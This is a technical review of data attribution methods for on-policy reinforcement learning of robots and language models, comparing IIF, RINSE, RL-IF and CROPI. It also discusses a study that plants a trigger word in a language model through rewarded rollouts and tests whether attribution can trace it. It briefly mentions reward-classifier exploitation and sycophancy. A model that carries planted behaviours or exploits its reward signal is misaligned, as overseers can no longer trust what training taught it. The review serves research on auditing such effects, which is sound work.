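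Here $d_\phi(s)$ is how often the policy visits state $s$. Liu and colleagues use only the second term, because they can compute it directly from the policy. Suppose deleting a record makes a robot more likely to turn left at the start of an episode. The next buffer will contain more left turns and more of the states the robot reaches by turning left. The action score reflects the extra left turns but not the resulting change in which states the robot visits afterward.

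Including these changes doesn't require a model of the environment, because the score of a whole trajectory is the sum of its action scores, as in the formula for a robot's expected return. Adding the scores of all the robot's earlier actions in the episode accounts for how it reached a state. The advantage also depends on later rewards, so a complete calculation would include the scores of later actions too. The sum becomes noisy in long episodes, which is one reason to prefer the action score alone.

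So the small contribution of $B$ is weak evidence that changes in later data hardly matter. On Ant and HalfCheetah, a different gait can change the robot's positions and speeds, and neither version of RL-IF accounts for this. The evidence supports leaving out this form of $B$ over two rounds of PPO on those tasks.

### Single prompts and single responses

The missing state term matters less for a language model that gives one response to each prompt, because the state is the prompt, which usually comes from a dataset that the policy does not affect. The action is the whole response, so the score of the record is $\nabla\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$, the sum of the scores of the response's tokens.

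Rege proves more generally that, when the policy affects later data only through the probabilities of its actions, importance weighting gives the exact resampled effect on average. Its variance makes it impractical for long responses over many rounds, however. If the policy can also affect later data in other, unknown ways, even replaying every possible log would not determine this effect, because the replays don't show which log the changed policy would collect.

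Attribution has to treat the whole response as one unit. Hu and colleagues did this when they extended their local method to language models, scoring each prompt and response together. If a method scores tokens separately, each token's state includes the earlier part of the response, which the policy wrote, so the missing term matters again.

An agent that uses tools or talks with a user over several turns is more like the robot, because its earlier actions affect what it reads next. The score therefore has to include everything the agent has written so far in the rollout. If the training system also selects prompts by the policy's success rate, the score of a response doesn't include how a deletion changes which prompts come later.

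## Which fixed-data methods work inside on-policy training?

Within a single round of PPO, the buffer is fixed and there is no sampling effect, so fixed-data methods apply directly when the attribution target is the policy at the end of the round.

### Scoring one buffer

Hu and colleagues built their local method on this fact. It scores each record in the buffer by its effect on one of two targets. The first is the log-probability of a particular action in a particular state, which helps explain why the agent learned to take that action. The second is the return target that RL-IF later adopted, but with the opposite sign, so it rises with the expected return. The reference policy for the return target is the policy at the start of the round. The buffer already contains that policy's rollouts, so the method needs no extra ones.

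The score is TracIn over the updates of one round, without the factors for learning rate and batch size. A positive score on the return target means removing the record should raise the return, so the record is harmful. TracIn does not account for how each update affects later ones, and even one round can contain many updates. In the control tasks, the algorithm typically made 320 per round, from ten passes over 2,048 records in minibatches of 64.

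To save time when filtering, Hu and colleagues use only the gradients at the start of the round, when PPO's ratio is 1 and the policy gradient of a record is $\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. The gradient of the return target is the average of this quantity over the buffer, so a record counts as harmful when its gradient points against the buffer's average gradient.

The two-armed policy shows how this can expose a mistake. At $\theta = 0$, the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for arm A and −0.5 for arm B. Suppose A is the better arm and the buffer holds four records:

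| Action | Estimated advantage | Push on $\theta$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +0.5 | −0.125 |
| A | +1 | +0.5 | −0.125 |
| B | −1 | +0.5 | −0.125 |
| A | −1 (wrong) | −0.5 | +0.125 |

The average push is 0.25. Only the record with the wrong advantage pushes the other way, and removing it doubles the average push to 0.5. The method finds the mistake because most of the advantages are correct, so if most were wrong, the same calculation would remove the correct records.

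### What the harmful records had in common

Hu and colleagues found that the most harmful records typically had wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, some of these records had a positive advantage for a poor move or a negative advantage for a good one. The researchers estimated the true advantages by averaging many rollouts, and found that many of the most harmful records had an advantage with the wrong sign and that the errors were often large.

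Filtering directly by the size of these errors worked as well as filtering by influence scores in FrozenLake. In MiniGrid, a navigation task with many more states, it did worse than standard PPO. The agent rarely visited the same state twice, so the estimates of the true advantages were unreliable.

Hu and colleagues used the action target to trace how an agent in a driving simulation learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from situations similar to the one in question. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and the ranking was mostly noise. The paper's removal experiments use the return target, so they do not test this account.

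In those experiments, Hu and colleagues removed every record with a harmful score from one round and retrained from the checkpoint at the start of that round. This usually gave a higher return than training on the full buffer, while removing a similar number of random records usually lowered the return. Filtering could fail when PPO's performance was getting worse, as in the ninth round of the driving task. Such failures are to be expected because a record's score depends on how well it agrees with the average gradient, so good records look harmful when that average points the wrong way.

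Hu and colleagues' method, IIF, filters out harmful records in every round. It reduced the number of rounds needed to match standard PPO by 20% to 67%, depending on the task. Removing only some of the harmful records often worked better than removing all of them. On LunarLander, removing an eighth of them saved 28% of the rounds on average, while removing all of them saved 9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because the effect of removing several records together is not the sum of their individual effects. They chose the best fraction for each task after trying several, with three seeds per setting, so the reported gains are probably somewhat overstated.

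They then applied IIF to GPT-Neo 2.7B, a language model they trained with PPO to write less toxic text. Filtering removed about half the responses in each round. The model needed a third as many rounds to match standard PPO, and each round took 45 seconds instead of 88. Much of the time saved per round came from training on less data. IIF beat standard PPO when its target was based on the probability of the whole response, but ended up no better than standard PPO when the original target for single actions was applied to tokens.

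### Several rounds of recorded buffers

A score for one round doesn't measure whether a record will help in later rounds. Estimating later effects is possible if the buffers from several rounds are saved and treated as one fixed dataset. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* takes this approach and defines its target with future rollouts from a better-performing policy. It reports that its scores correlate strongly with leave-one-out retraining on fixed buffers, which supports using them to predict the results of replaying those buffers. It also reports that filtering and reusing the stored buffers improves training without new interaction with the environment.

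Liu and colleagues turn the idea into a training algorithm called RINSE. It divides training into windows of up to five rounds and repeats four steps:

1. Run PPO as usual from a checkpoint and save the buffers and updates, ending the window early if the average return falls.
2. Score every record with RL-IF, leaving out the sampling term and using the window's last policy as the reference.
3. Remove a set fraction of the records with harmful scores, 10% in most tasks.
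4. Return to the checkpoint and retrain on what remains of the stored buffers.

Liu and colleagues justify leaving out the sampling term with evidence that it adds little. But that evidence is hardly necessary for RINSE, because its last step is a fixed-log replay. The retrained policy collects no new data until the window ends, so there is no sampling effect inside the window. The same scores could still be wrong for a live run in which the changed policy collected every later buffer.

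Rege describes a compromise between replay and full resampling. The changed policy collects its own data for the next $L$ rounds. After that, the original policy collects the data while the changed parameters continue to train. Setting $L = 0$ gives the average replay effect, and setting $L$ to the number of remaining rounds gives the full resampled effect. The error is the sum of the sampling contributions from the rounds after the first $L$. RINSE leaves out more, because it also stops following the changed parameters at the end of the window.

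Liu and colleagues compared RINSE with IIF and standard PPO on six control tasks. The table shows how much data and time each method needed to reach the same levels of return, with standard PPO as 100%:

| Task | Rollouts: IIF | Rollouts: RINSE | Time: IIF | Time: RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86% | 75% | 110% | 103% |
| HalfCheetah | 58% | 45% | 75% | 64% |
| LunarLander | 53% | 50% | 76% | 90% |
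| BipedalWalker | 75% | 47% | 95% | 68% |
| Hopper | 72% | 64% | 95% | 89% |
| FrozenLake | 64% | 54% | 133% | 116% |

RINSE reportedly needed 42.8% fewer rollouts than standard PPO on average, although the figures for the six tasks average about 44%. It saves less time than this because scoring and retraining make each round 62% to 128% longer. On Ant and FrozenLake, RINSE took longer than standard PPO to reach the same return. It is therefore most attractive where collecting data is slow or expensive, as with a physical robot.

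RINSE's improvement comes partly from its scores and partly from the rule that ends a window when the return falls. When Liu and colleagues used fixed-length windows instead, training on Ant and BipedalWalker was slow and erratic.

Liu and colleagues also varied the maximum length of the window from one round to ten on Ant and HalfCheetah. Longer windows helped up to about five rounds. Beyond that, there was no further benefit, and the longest windows sometimes did slightly worse. They attribute this to the stored data, which differ more and more from what the retrained policy would collect in the later rounds of a long window. The amount removed also mattered. On HalfCheetah, removing half or all of the harmful records left the final return below that of standard PPO.

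RINSE also worked on GPT-Neo 2.7B, where Liu and colleagues trained a small adapter to reduce toxicity, using windows of two rounds. One classifier supplied the reward and another measured the results, which guards against counting exploitation of the first as improvement. RINSE reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard PPO and more than twice as fast as IIF, even though each step took about 1.5 times as long as a standard one. At the same level of toxicity, text from RINSE was no less fluent or varied.

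IIF did less well in Liu and colleagues' experiment than in Hu and colleagues' own, where it cut the total running time to about a quarter. This is probably because Hu and colleagues removed all the harmful responses, about half the data, while Liu and colleagues set the removal fraction to 10%. The training setups also differed in other ways, so the two speed-ups are not directly comparable.

### Scoring prompts with old responses

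Removing a prompt is well defined even in on-policy training, but the prompt's gradient is hard to compute because it depends on the current policy's responses. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* reports that, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, generating a batch of responses took 320 seconds, while computing gradients and updating the model took 36 seconds. Sampling new responses to every prompt just to decide which prompts to use would cancel out much of the benefit of selecting them.

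The paper's method, CROPI, samples several responses to each prompt from the initial model before training and reuses them throughout. Let $\beta$ be the initial policy, $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K$ its stored responses to a prompt $p$, and $\hat A_k$ the advantage of response $k$ compared with the others. The estimated gradient for the current policy is

$$\hat g(\theta,p) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|\tau_k|}\sum_{t}\frac{\pi_\theta(x_{k,t}\mid s_{k,t})}{\beta(x_{k,t}\mid s_{k,t})}\,\hat A_k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x_{k,t}\mid s_{k,t}),$$

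where $x_{k,t}$ is a token and $s_{k,t}$ is the text before it. The ratio is a token-level importance weight, so the text before each token still follows the initial model.

CROPI compresses these gradients by keeping a random 1% of their coordinates and applying a random projection. It then scores each training prompt by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the summed gradient of a set of validation prompts. A high score means a small step on the prompt should improve performance on the validation set. If there are several validation sets, CROPI ranks prompts separately for each and adds the reciprocals of the ranks, which favours prompts near the top of any list. It trains with GRPO on the top tenth, then scores all prompts again with the updated policy.

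The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems and rescored the prompts every 200 steps. The table shows the average accuracy after 1,000 steps on the two benchmarks from which they drew the validation prompts, excluding those prompts themselves:

| Prompts used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All prompts | 69.4% |
| A random tenth, drawn again in each phase | 68.0% |
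| The top tenth, scored once at the start | 68.7% |
| The top tenth, scored again in each phase (CROPI) | 70.3% |

CROPI matched training on all the prompts in 2.66 times fewer steps, and was 2.16 times faster when scoring time was included. It also scored about one percentage point higher on the targeted benchmarks with two other models, one with 7 billion parameters. The comparison with random selection shows that the benefit doesn't come just from using fewer prompts. But the differences in final accuracy are small and could be partly due to noise between runs.

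Rescoring helps because a prompt's value changes as the model learns, but each new score is still computed from the initial model's responses. At the final rescoring, the initial model solved the top-ranked prompts for one benchmark about 53% of the time, compared with 87% for the current model. The stored responses therefore contained many more failures than the current model would have produced.

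To test the effect of this drift, the researchers took 50 problems at step 200 and compared gradients from stored responses with gradients from new ones. The cosine similarity was above 0.6 for 40 of the problems. But when they used each set of gradients to rank the problems by their similarity to one another, the top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by only 28.8%, compared with about 10% by chance. Two gradients can point in roughly the same direction and still give different rankings when many problems have similar scores. Noise in the new gradients, which use only eight responses per problem, may also explain some of the disagreement.

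The test covered only step 200, although the 1.5-billion-parameter run went on to use stored responses at steps 400, 600 and 800, when the policy had probably moved further away. The test also left out problems that either model always solved or always failed. If the initial model always failed a problem, every stored response has zero advantage, so the problem has no gradient and CROPI can't select it. This remains true even after the policy has learned to solve the problem occasionally, which is when training on it might be most useful. Of about 47,000 training problems, CROPI computed gradients for only about 19,000 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

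### Buffers that keep old experience

Many reinforcement learning algorithms add new transitions to a *replay buffer* of old ones and train on samples from the whole buffer. The current policy produces the new data, but most of the data come from earlier policies, so the training is off-policy. It falls between offline reinforcement learning and PPO.

*Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats the finished buffer as a fixed dataset. It defines an experience's influence as the change in performance when a new agent trains on the buffer without that experience. The other experiences stay, including those the original agent would never have collected without the removed one. The new agent also trains on the finished buffer from the start, whereas the original agent's buffer started empty and grew, so the two agents would probably differ even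 if nothing were removed.

Retraining once per experience would take an estimated 462 days for Humanoid, a simulated walking figure. Hiraoka and colleagues avoid this by giving each experience a random mask that switches off about half of the network, so that only the other half trains on that experience. To estimate what the agent would be like without the experience, they reverse the mask and run the half that did not train on it. This took less than two days for Humanoid.

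However, an experience can still influence the unused half indirectly. It can change the value targets, and so what the network learns from a second experience whose mask lets it update that half.

Hiraoka and colleagues tested whether the estimates had the right sign for an experience's effect on its own loss. The sign was right for more than 90% of experiences when the loss measured value estimates, and for more than 70% to 90%, depending on the task, when it measured the policy. This is an easy test, because the half of a network that trained on an experience should fit it better than the other half. The test does not compare the estimates with the results of retraining, or measure the effect on experience collected later.

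### DPO on fresh pairs

When developers repeat DPO on newly generated pairs, as in the online stage of Yi-Lightning, the pairs are fixed within each round, so attribution can use the gradient for a single pair unchanged. Across rounds, deleting a pair also has a sampling effect, because it changes the model that generates later pairs.

A version of the two-armed policy shows the difference. The policy has two possible responses, A and B, and the judge always prefers A. In each round, we sample two responses from the policy, which form a preference pair if they differ and provide no training signal if they are the same. The reference policy is the policy at the start of the round, so every margin begins at zero, and we can choose the step size so that each pair raises $\theta$ by 1.

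Suppose the first round produces a pair and raises $\theta$ from 0 to 1. In the second round, the probability that the two responses differ is $2 \times 0.731 \times 0.269 = 0.393$, so the expected final value of $\theta$ is 1.393. If we delete the first pair, the policy starts the second round at 0, where this probability is 0.5, and the expected final value is 0.5. The resampled effect of the deletion is therefore $-0.893$.

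Fixed-log replay gives an effect of $-1$, whether or not the second round produced a pair. The sampling effect is thus $+0.107$, which offsets part of the deletion's effect. A policy that has learned less produces more varied responses, which are more likely to form a useful pair. In the earlier example with REINFORCE, the sampling effect had the opposite sign and increased the deletion's effect.

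As with PPO's stored probabilities, the choice of reference policy can change the result of replaying the same data. The replay above resets the reference to the changed policy at the start of the second round. If it instead keeps the recorded reference, which is at $\theta = 1$, the margin of a recorded pair starts below zero and the update is slightly larger. With $\beta = 0.1$, the effect of the deletion is then $-0.95$ instead of $-1$.

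### Useful scores and accurate scores

A filter can improve training even if its scores are inaccurate. On Ant, the scores RINSE uses had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the effects of removing data, yet RINSE raised the highest average return from 734 to 1,643. On FrozenLake, RL-IF without the sampling term predicted the effects of single removals no better than TracIn did, but RINSE needed fewer rollouts than IIF, which uses TracIn.

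One reason is that filtering removes many records at once, so errors in individual scores can cancel out as long as the removed group is harmful on balance. Filtering can also speed up training for reasons that have little to do with identifying particular records. In the example with four records, removing the one with the wrong advantage doubled the average push on $\theta$. Keeping all four records and doubling the learning rate would have moved $\theta$ just as far.

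In a larger network, filtering changes the direction of the update as well as its size, so a higher learning rate would not reproduce its effect exactly. But Hu and colleagues trained most of their control tasks with plain gradient descent, in which a larger average gradient means a larger step. Random removal doesn't control for this, because it leaves the average gradient about the same size. A better control would run standard PPO with steps the same size as those in the filtered run.

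Even if filtering beat that control, it would show only that the removed records were worse for training than the ones that stayed. Testing whether a score equals the leave-one-out effect in a live run requires comparing it with resampled retraining. IIF's faster training and CROPI's higher accuracy can't replace that comparison.

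## Can attribution find the rollouts that taught a language model a behaviour?

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a language model during GRPO training, so that its cause was known in advance, and then tried to trace it back to the responsible rollouts. The evaluation tool, BehaviorTrace, also checks whether simpler explanations could account for the scores.

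Nautiyal first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, for 200 supervised steps on ten examples linking the nonsense word "frobnitz" to another, "QZXBT". GRPO can only reinforce a word that the policy sometimes produces, and without this warm-up the model would almost never produce "QZXBT". The model then trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps, in which some early rollouts earned a bonus for containing the planted word. Nautiyal ran the whole procedure with three seeds. By step 100, the behaviour was about 82% to 93% saturated.

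### Did the rewarded rollouts cause the behaviour?

Nautiyal tested this in an earlier, closely matched setup, where the bonuses continued throughout training. Retraining without the rewarded rollouts lowered the rate of the behaviour by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs, while leaving out random rollouts changed nothing. The rewarded rollouts therefore contributed to the behaviour as a group, although the warm-up had already introduced it.

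The paper describes this check only as "leave-out retraining". It does not state whether the changed policy sampled its own later rollouts or trained on recorded ones, so the reductions could be either resampled effects or fixed-log replay effects. The main experiment's logs can't be used to replay training, because they hold only hashes, short codes that identify a text but can't reproduce it. If the earlier setup kept the same kind of log, its retraining probably used new rollouts.

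### Finding the right part of the run

Nautiyal first tested how well TracIn, a version of TRAK, and GAS ranked training steps. GAS is TracIn with every gradient rescaled to length 1, so that only its direction counts. *Precision*, the share of the top-ranked steps that were responsible according to the record of planted rewards, was about 0.40, compared with about 0.09 for a random ranking.

However, ranking the steps by the length of their gradients did about as well. This control has no attribution target, so it would give the same ranking for the nonsense word as for any other behaviour. It reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance, and on two of the three seeds it matched or beat the best method with a target.

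The responsible steps were concentrated in an early part of the run that Nautiyal calls the trained window. Inside it, 43% to 47% of the steps were responsible, depending on the seed, compared with 8% to 10% over the whole run. Picking steps at random from the window would give a precision of about 0.45, slightly better than the methods achieved. The methods found the window, but they all scored near chance at identifying the responsible steps within it. A baseline modelled on Hu and colleagues' local method gave every step in the window the same score.

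With this window, almost half the steps are responsible, so even a perfect ranking is only about 2.2 times as precise as a random one. This makes it hard to distinguish a method with some ability from one with none.

### Why gradient size follows reward

GRPO makes the size of an update depend on how much the rewards within a group vary. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact relationship for rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose that $k$ of the $G$ responses to a prompt earn a reward. The average reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is

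$$\text{sd} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

To compute the advantages, GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Every rewarded response then has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, and every other response has $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. Averaging the policy gradients over the group gives

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \hat A_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) = \text{sd}\,\big(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\big),$$

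where $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the mean gradients of the log-probability for rewarded and unrewarded responses. For groups of eight, the advantages and the factor in front of the update are:

| Rewarded responses | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not | Factor in GRPO | Factor without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
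| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group. But if one of them contains the planted word and earns a bonus, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the group produces an update. A bonus of 0.01 gives the same advantage as a bonus of 1, because the group's standard deviation scales with the bonus. A planted reward can therefore create the large gradients that reveal the training step where it was applied.

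Groups with no variation are also common in ordinary training. Bay and Yearick use the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect. A ranking by gradient size would therefore separate steps with mixed groups from steps without them, even if nobody had planted anything.

Nautiyal describes the mechanism as specific to advantages divided by the standard deviation, but the last column of the table suggests a broader cause. Without the division, groups with identical rewards still contribute nothing and evenly split groups still contribute most, though a small bonus would have only a small effect.

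Gradient size matters to influence because a larger gradient moves the parameters further. That ranking by size succeeded shows the test was too easy, but it doesn't show that the other scores were wrong. A harder test could plant two words at different times and check whether each method can identify which steps taught which word.

The record of planted rewards is also an imperfect measure of influence. Once the policy uses the word in 90% of its responses, 43% of groups will contain it in all eight responses. If those responses all earn the same bonus and their other rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. A perfectly accurate influence score would rank such a group low, and the precision measure would count this as a mistake.

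### Can gradient size mislead in DPO?

DPO doesn't compare rewards within a group, so reward variation can't have this effect there. Instead, a pair's gradient weight falls smoothly as its margin grows, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) also derives. The weight never reaches zero, so DPO has no sudden change between steps that train the model and steps that don't.

The more general problem, that a gradient's length can obscure its direction, does occur with fixed data. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes a *low-loss penalty*, in which gradient methods consistently rate examples that the model already predicts confidently as uninfluential because their gradients are short. To correct for this, *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) proposed GAS, which performed best in the paper's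 tests on poisoned text, where the training data were fixed. In BehaviorTrace, however, GAS did no better than chance within the trained window, so correcting for length did not solve the problem.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, found a related problem in both GRPO and DPO. Their filter scores each example by the dot product of its gradient with the average gradient of its minibatch, and removes those with negative scores. But the average includes the example itself:

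$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i\cdot g_j = \frac{1}{b}\lVert g_j\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i\neq j} g_i\cdot g_j$$

The first term is always positive and grows with the square of the gradient's length. Suppose seven gradients are $(1, 0)$ and the eighth is $(-1, 10)$. The average is $(0.75, 1.25)$, so the eighth scores 11.75 and stays in the batch, although it opposes the other seven in the first coordinate, the only one where they are nonzero. If the eighth is left out of the average, the average is $(1, 0)$ and the eighth scores −1.

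In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the first term made up most of the score in both algorithms. For DPO, they corrupted 40% of the preference pairs in UltraFeedback by mismatching responses and flipping labels. Leaving out the first term raised final accuracy on clean preferences from 44.1% to 52.0%. In GRPO on grade-school mathematics, leaving it out made little difference (54.2% accuracy compared with 54.8%). These experiments show that a single long gradient can distort scores even when every preference pair comes from a fixed dataset. However, they measure the benefit for training, not whether a score identifies the source of a behaviour.

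### When the behaviour becomes the normal response

Nautiyal also tried to rank individual rollouts, using GAS on the checkpoints at step 100. Because the logs didn't contain the original text, this test used new responses generated from the checkpoints. The model had never trained on these responses, so they had no leave-one-out effects to estimate. The test could only measure whether GAS ranked responses with the planted behaviour above those without it.

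At that point, most responses already showed the behaviour. If a policy uses a word 90% of the time, the log-probability of using it is −0.11 and that of leaving it out is −2.30. Responses without the word therefore tend to be less probable overall, and a program can often pick them out by their low average log-probability, without checking for the word itself. If the policy uses the word 50% of the time, both choices have a log-probability of −0.69, so the word no longer creates this difference.

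Nautiyal calls the average log-probability *fluency*. On all three checkpoints, it predicted the behaviour at least as well as every gradient method tested on the same responses. Its advantage was smallest on the checkpoint where the behaviour was least common, as this explanation predicts.

Fluency also affects the gradients. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own output score is $1-p$, so less likely tokens have larger gradients. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) finds that the size of the gradient over all the model's parameters is also roughly proportional to $1-p$. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that unlikely tokens dominate the update when the data come from a policy close to the current one, but likely tokens dominate when the data are further off-policy,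 because clipping suppresses the unlikely ones. GAS removes differences in the size of whole-response gradients, but a few unlikely tokens can still determine the direction of a response's gradient.

The responses in a fixed DPO dataset don't change during training, so a behaviour can't become more common in the data as the model learns it. Fluency could still be misleading if, for example, the responses that show a behaviour happen to resemble the model's own style. An investigator who scored new responses from a DPO-trained model would face the same problem as Nautiyal. The confound comes from testing on text that the policy wrote after learning the behaviour, and on-policy training produces large amounts of such text.

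### Different seeds, different verdicts

To control for fluency, Nautiyal removed the part of each score that a linear function of fluency could predict, then measured the probability that a response with the behaviour ranks above one without it on the remaining score, where 0.5 is chance. GAS and gradient length each beat chance on two of the three seeds, but not the same two.

Sampling new responses from a single checkpoint was enough to reverse a conclusion. On two extra sets of responses, GAS scored 0.446 for one seed's checkpoint and 0.526 for another's. The usual confidence interval does not reflect this variation, because it is computed by resampling the responses in one set and leaves out differences between sets and between training runs. With only two sets per checkpoint, Nautiyal could not determine how much of the disagreement between seeds came from training and how much from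 sampling.

Attribution scores are unstable on fixed data too. In one experiment, *f-INE* swapped the order of two images of the digit 1 in the training data for a small network. An image had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Across repeated runs with shuffled data, influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all selected inconsistent sets of influential examples.

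With fixed data, researchers can average over many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) did this for 50 text sequences, using 50 seeds. For each seed, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each omitted one sequence, a total of 2,550 runs. Models with the same seed had the same starting parameters and data order, so comparing them isolated the effect of the missing sequence as far as possible.

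A single rollout can't be measured across runs, because it exists in only one. One alternative is to measure something that every run shares, such as the rule that awards a bonus. Nautiyal's causal check comes close, since it removed all the rewarded rollouts together. This may be partly why its results were consistent when the scores for individual rollouts were not.

### One word in a long response

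Nautiyal did find one signal on all three seeds. The gradient of the planted word's tokens aligned with a target gradient computed where the word occurred in a real response, while the gradients of whole responses did not.

A response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and only a few of those tokens express the behaviour. Suppose one token in a 200-token response has a gradient that points along the target, and the other 199 have gradients of the same length, perpendicular to the target and to one another. The cosine similarity between the whole response and the target is $1/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.07$. Real token gradients overlap and differ in length, but the example shows how the other tokens in a long response can mask one that matches the target.

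The context of the target also mattered. When Nautiyal placed the word in an artificial continuation, the alignment was near zero or negative, and clearly negative on one seed. Before running the test, Nautiyal required the confidence interval to lie above 0.05 for the real context and below 0.05 for the artificial one. All three seeds met this condition. A badly chosen target can therefore give misleading results even when the gradients are correct.

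Neither problem is specific to on-policy training. A preference pair can also contain a few relevant words among hundreds of others. Text that the two responses share tends to cancel in DPO's gradient, but most pairs differ throughout. An unrealistic target could also mislead an investigator working with preference pairs.

The token-level result doesn't yet provide a way to find unknown causes. Nautiyal had to know which word to look for, and a text search could find most of the responsible rollouts. The model also uses the same parameters to read a token and to produce it, which may strengthen the alignment for a single word. It is unknown whether the signal would also appear for a behaviour such as sycophancy, which is spread across many words and may come from examples that don't resemble it. Nautiyal did not test whether removing the rollouts with the strongest token-level alignment would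 weaken the behaviour.

### Is self-generated data to blame?

These methods may have failed because the model generated its own training data. The sampling effect could well be large in this experiment. If a policy uses the planted word in 1% of its responses, a group of eight contains it at least once 7.7% of the time. If early rollouts raise the rate to 10%, this happens 57% of the time, giving the model many more chances to earn the bonus. Some of the early rollouts' influence would then pass through these later groups. None of the methods Nautiyal tested accounts for this, whereas RL-IF, from Liu and colleagues, estimates the sampling effect separately.

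BehaviorTrace doesn't show that the sampling effect caused the failure. Gradient size, fluency, a lack of room for improvement and the dilution of a few tokens in a long response could each have produced poor scores without it. Attribution can also fail on fixed data. Rosser and Lee filtered supervised examples with little effect, although Goodfire reduced a harmful behaviour by filtering DPO pairs.

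The experiment was also small, with one model of 1.5 billion parameters and one planted word. GAS was the only gradient attribution method Nautiyal tested on individual rollouts with a control for fluency, and all of those tests used checkpoints from step 100. TracIn or TRAK might do better on individual rollouts, and a larger model or a different behaviour might give a different result.

Removing the same planted rollouts from two training runs, one that replays a fixed log and one that resamples, would help isolate the effect of sampling. If the attribution scores predicted the result of the replay run but not the resampled one, sampling would be the likely cause of the failure. If they predicted neither, the attribution methods would have a problem that using fixed data could not solve on its own.
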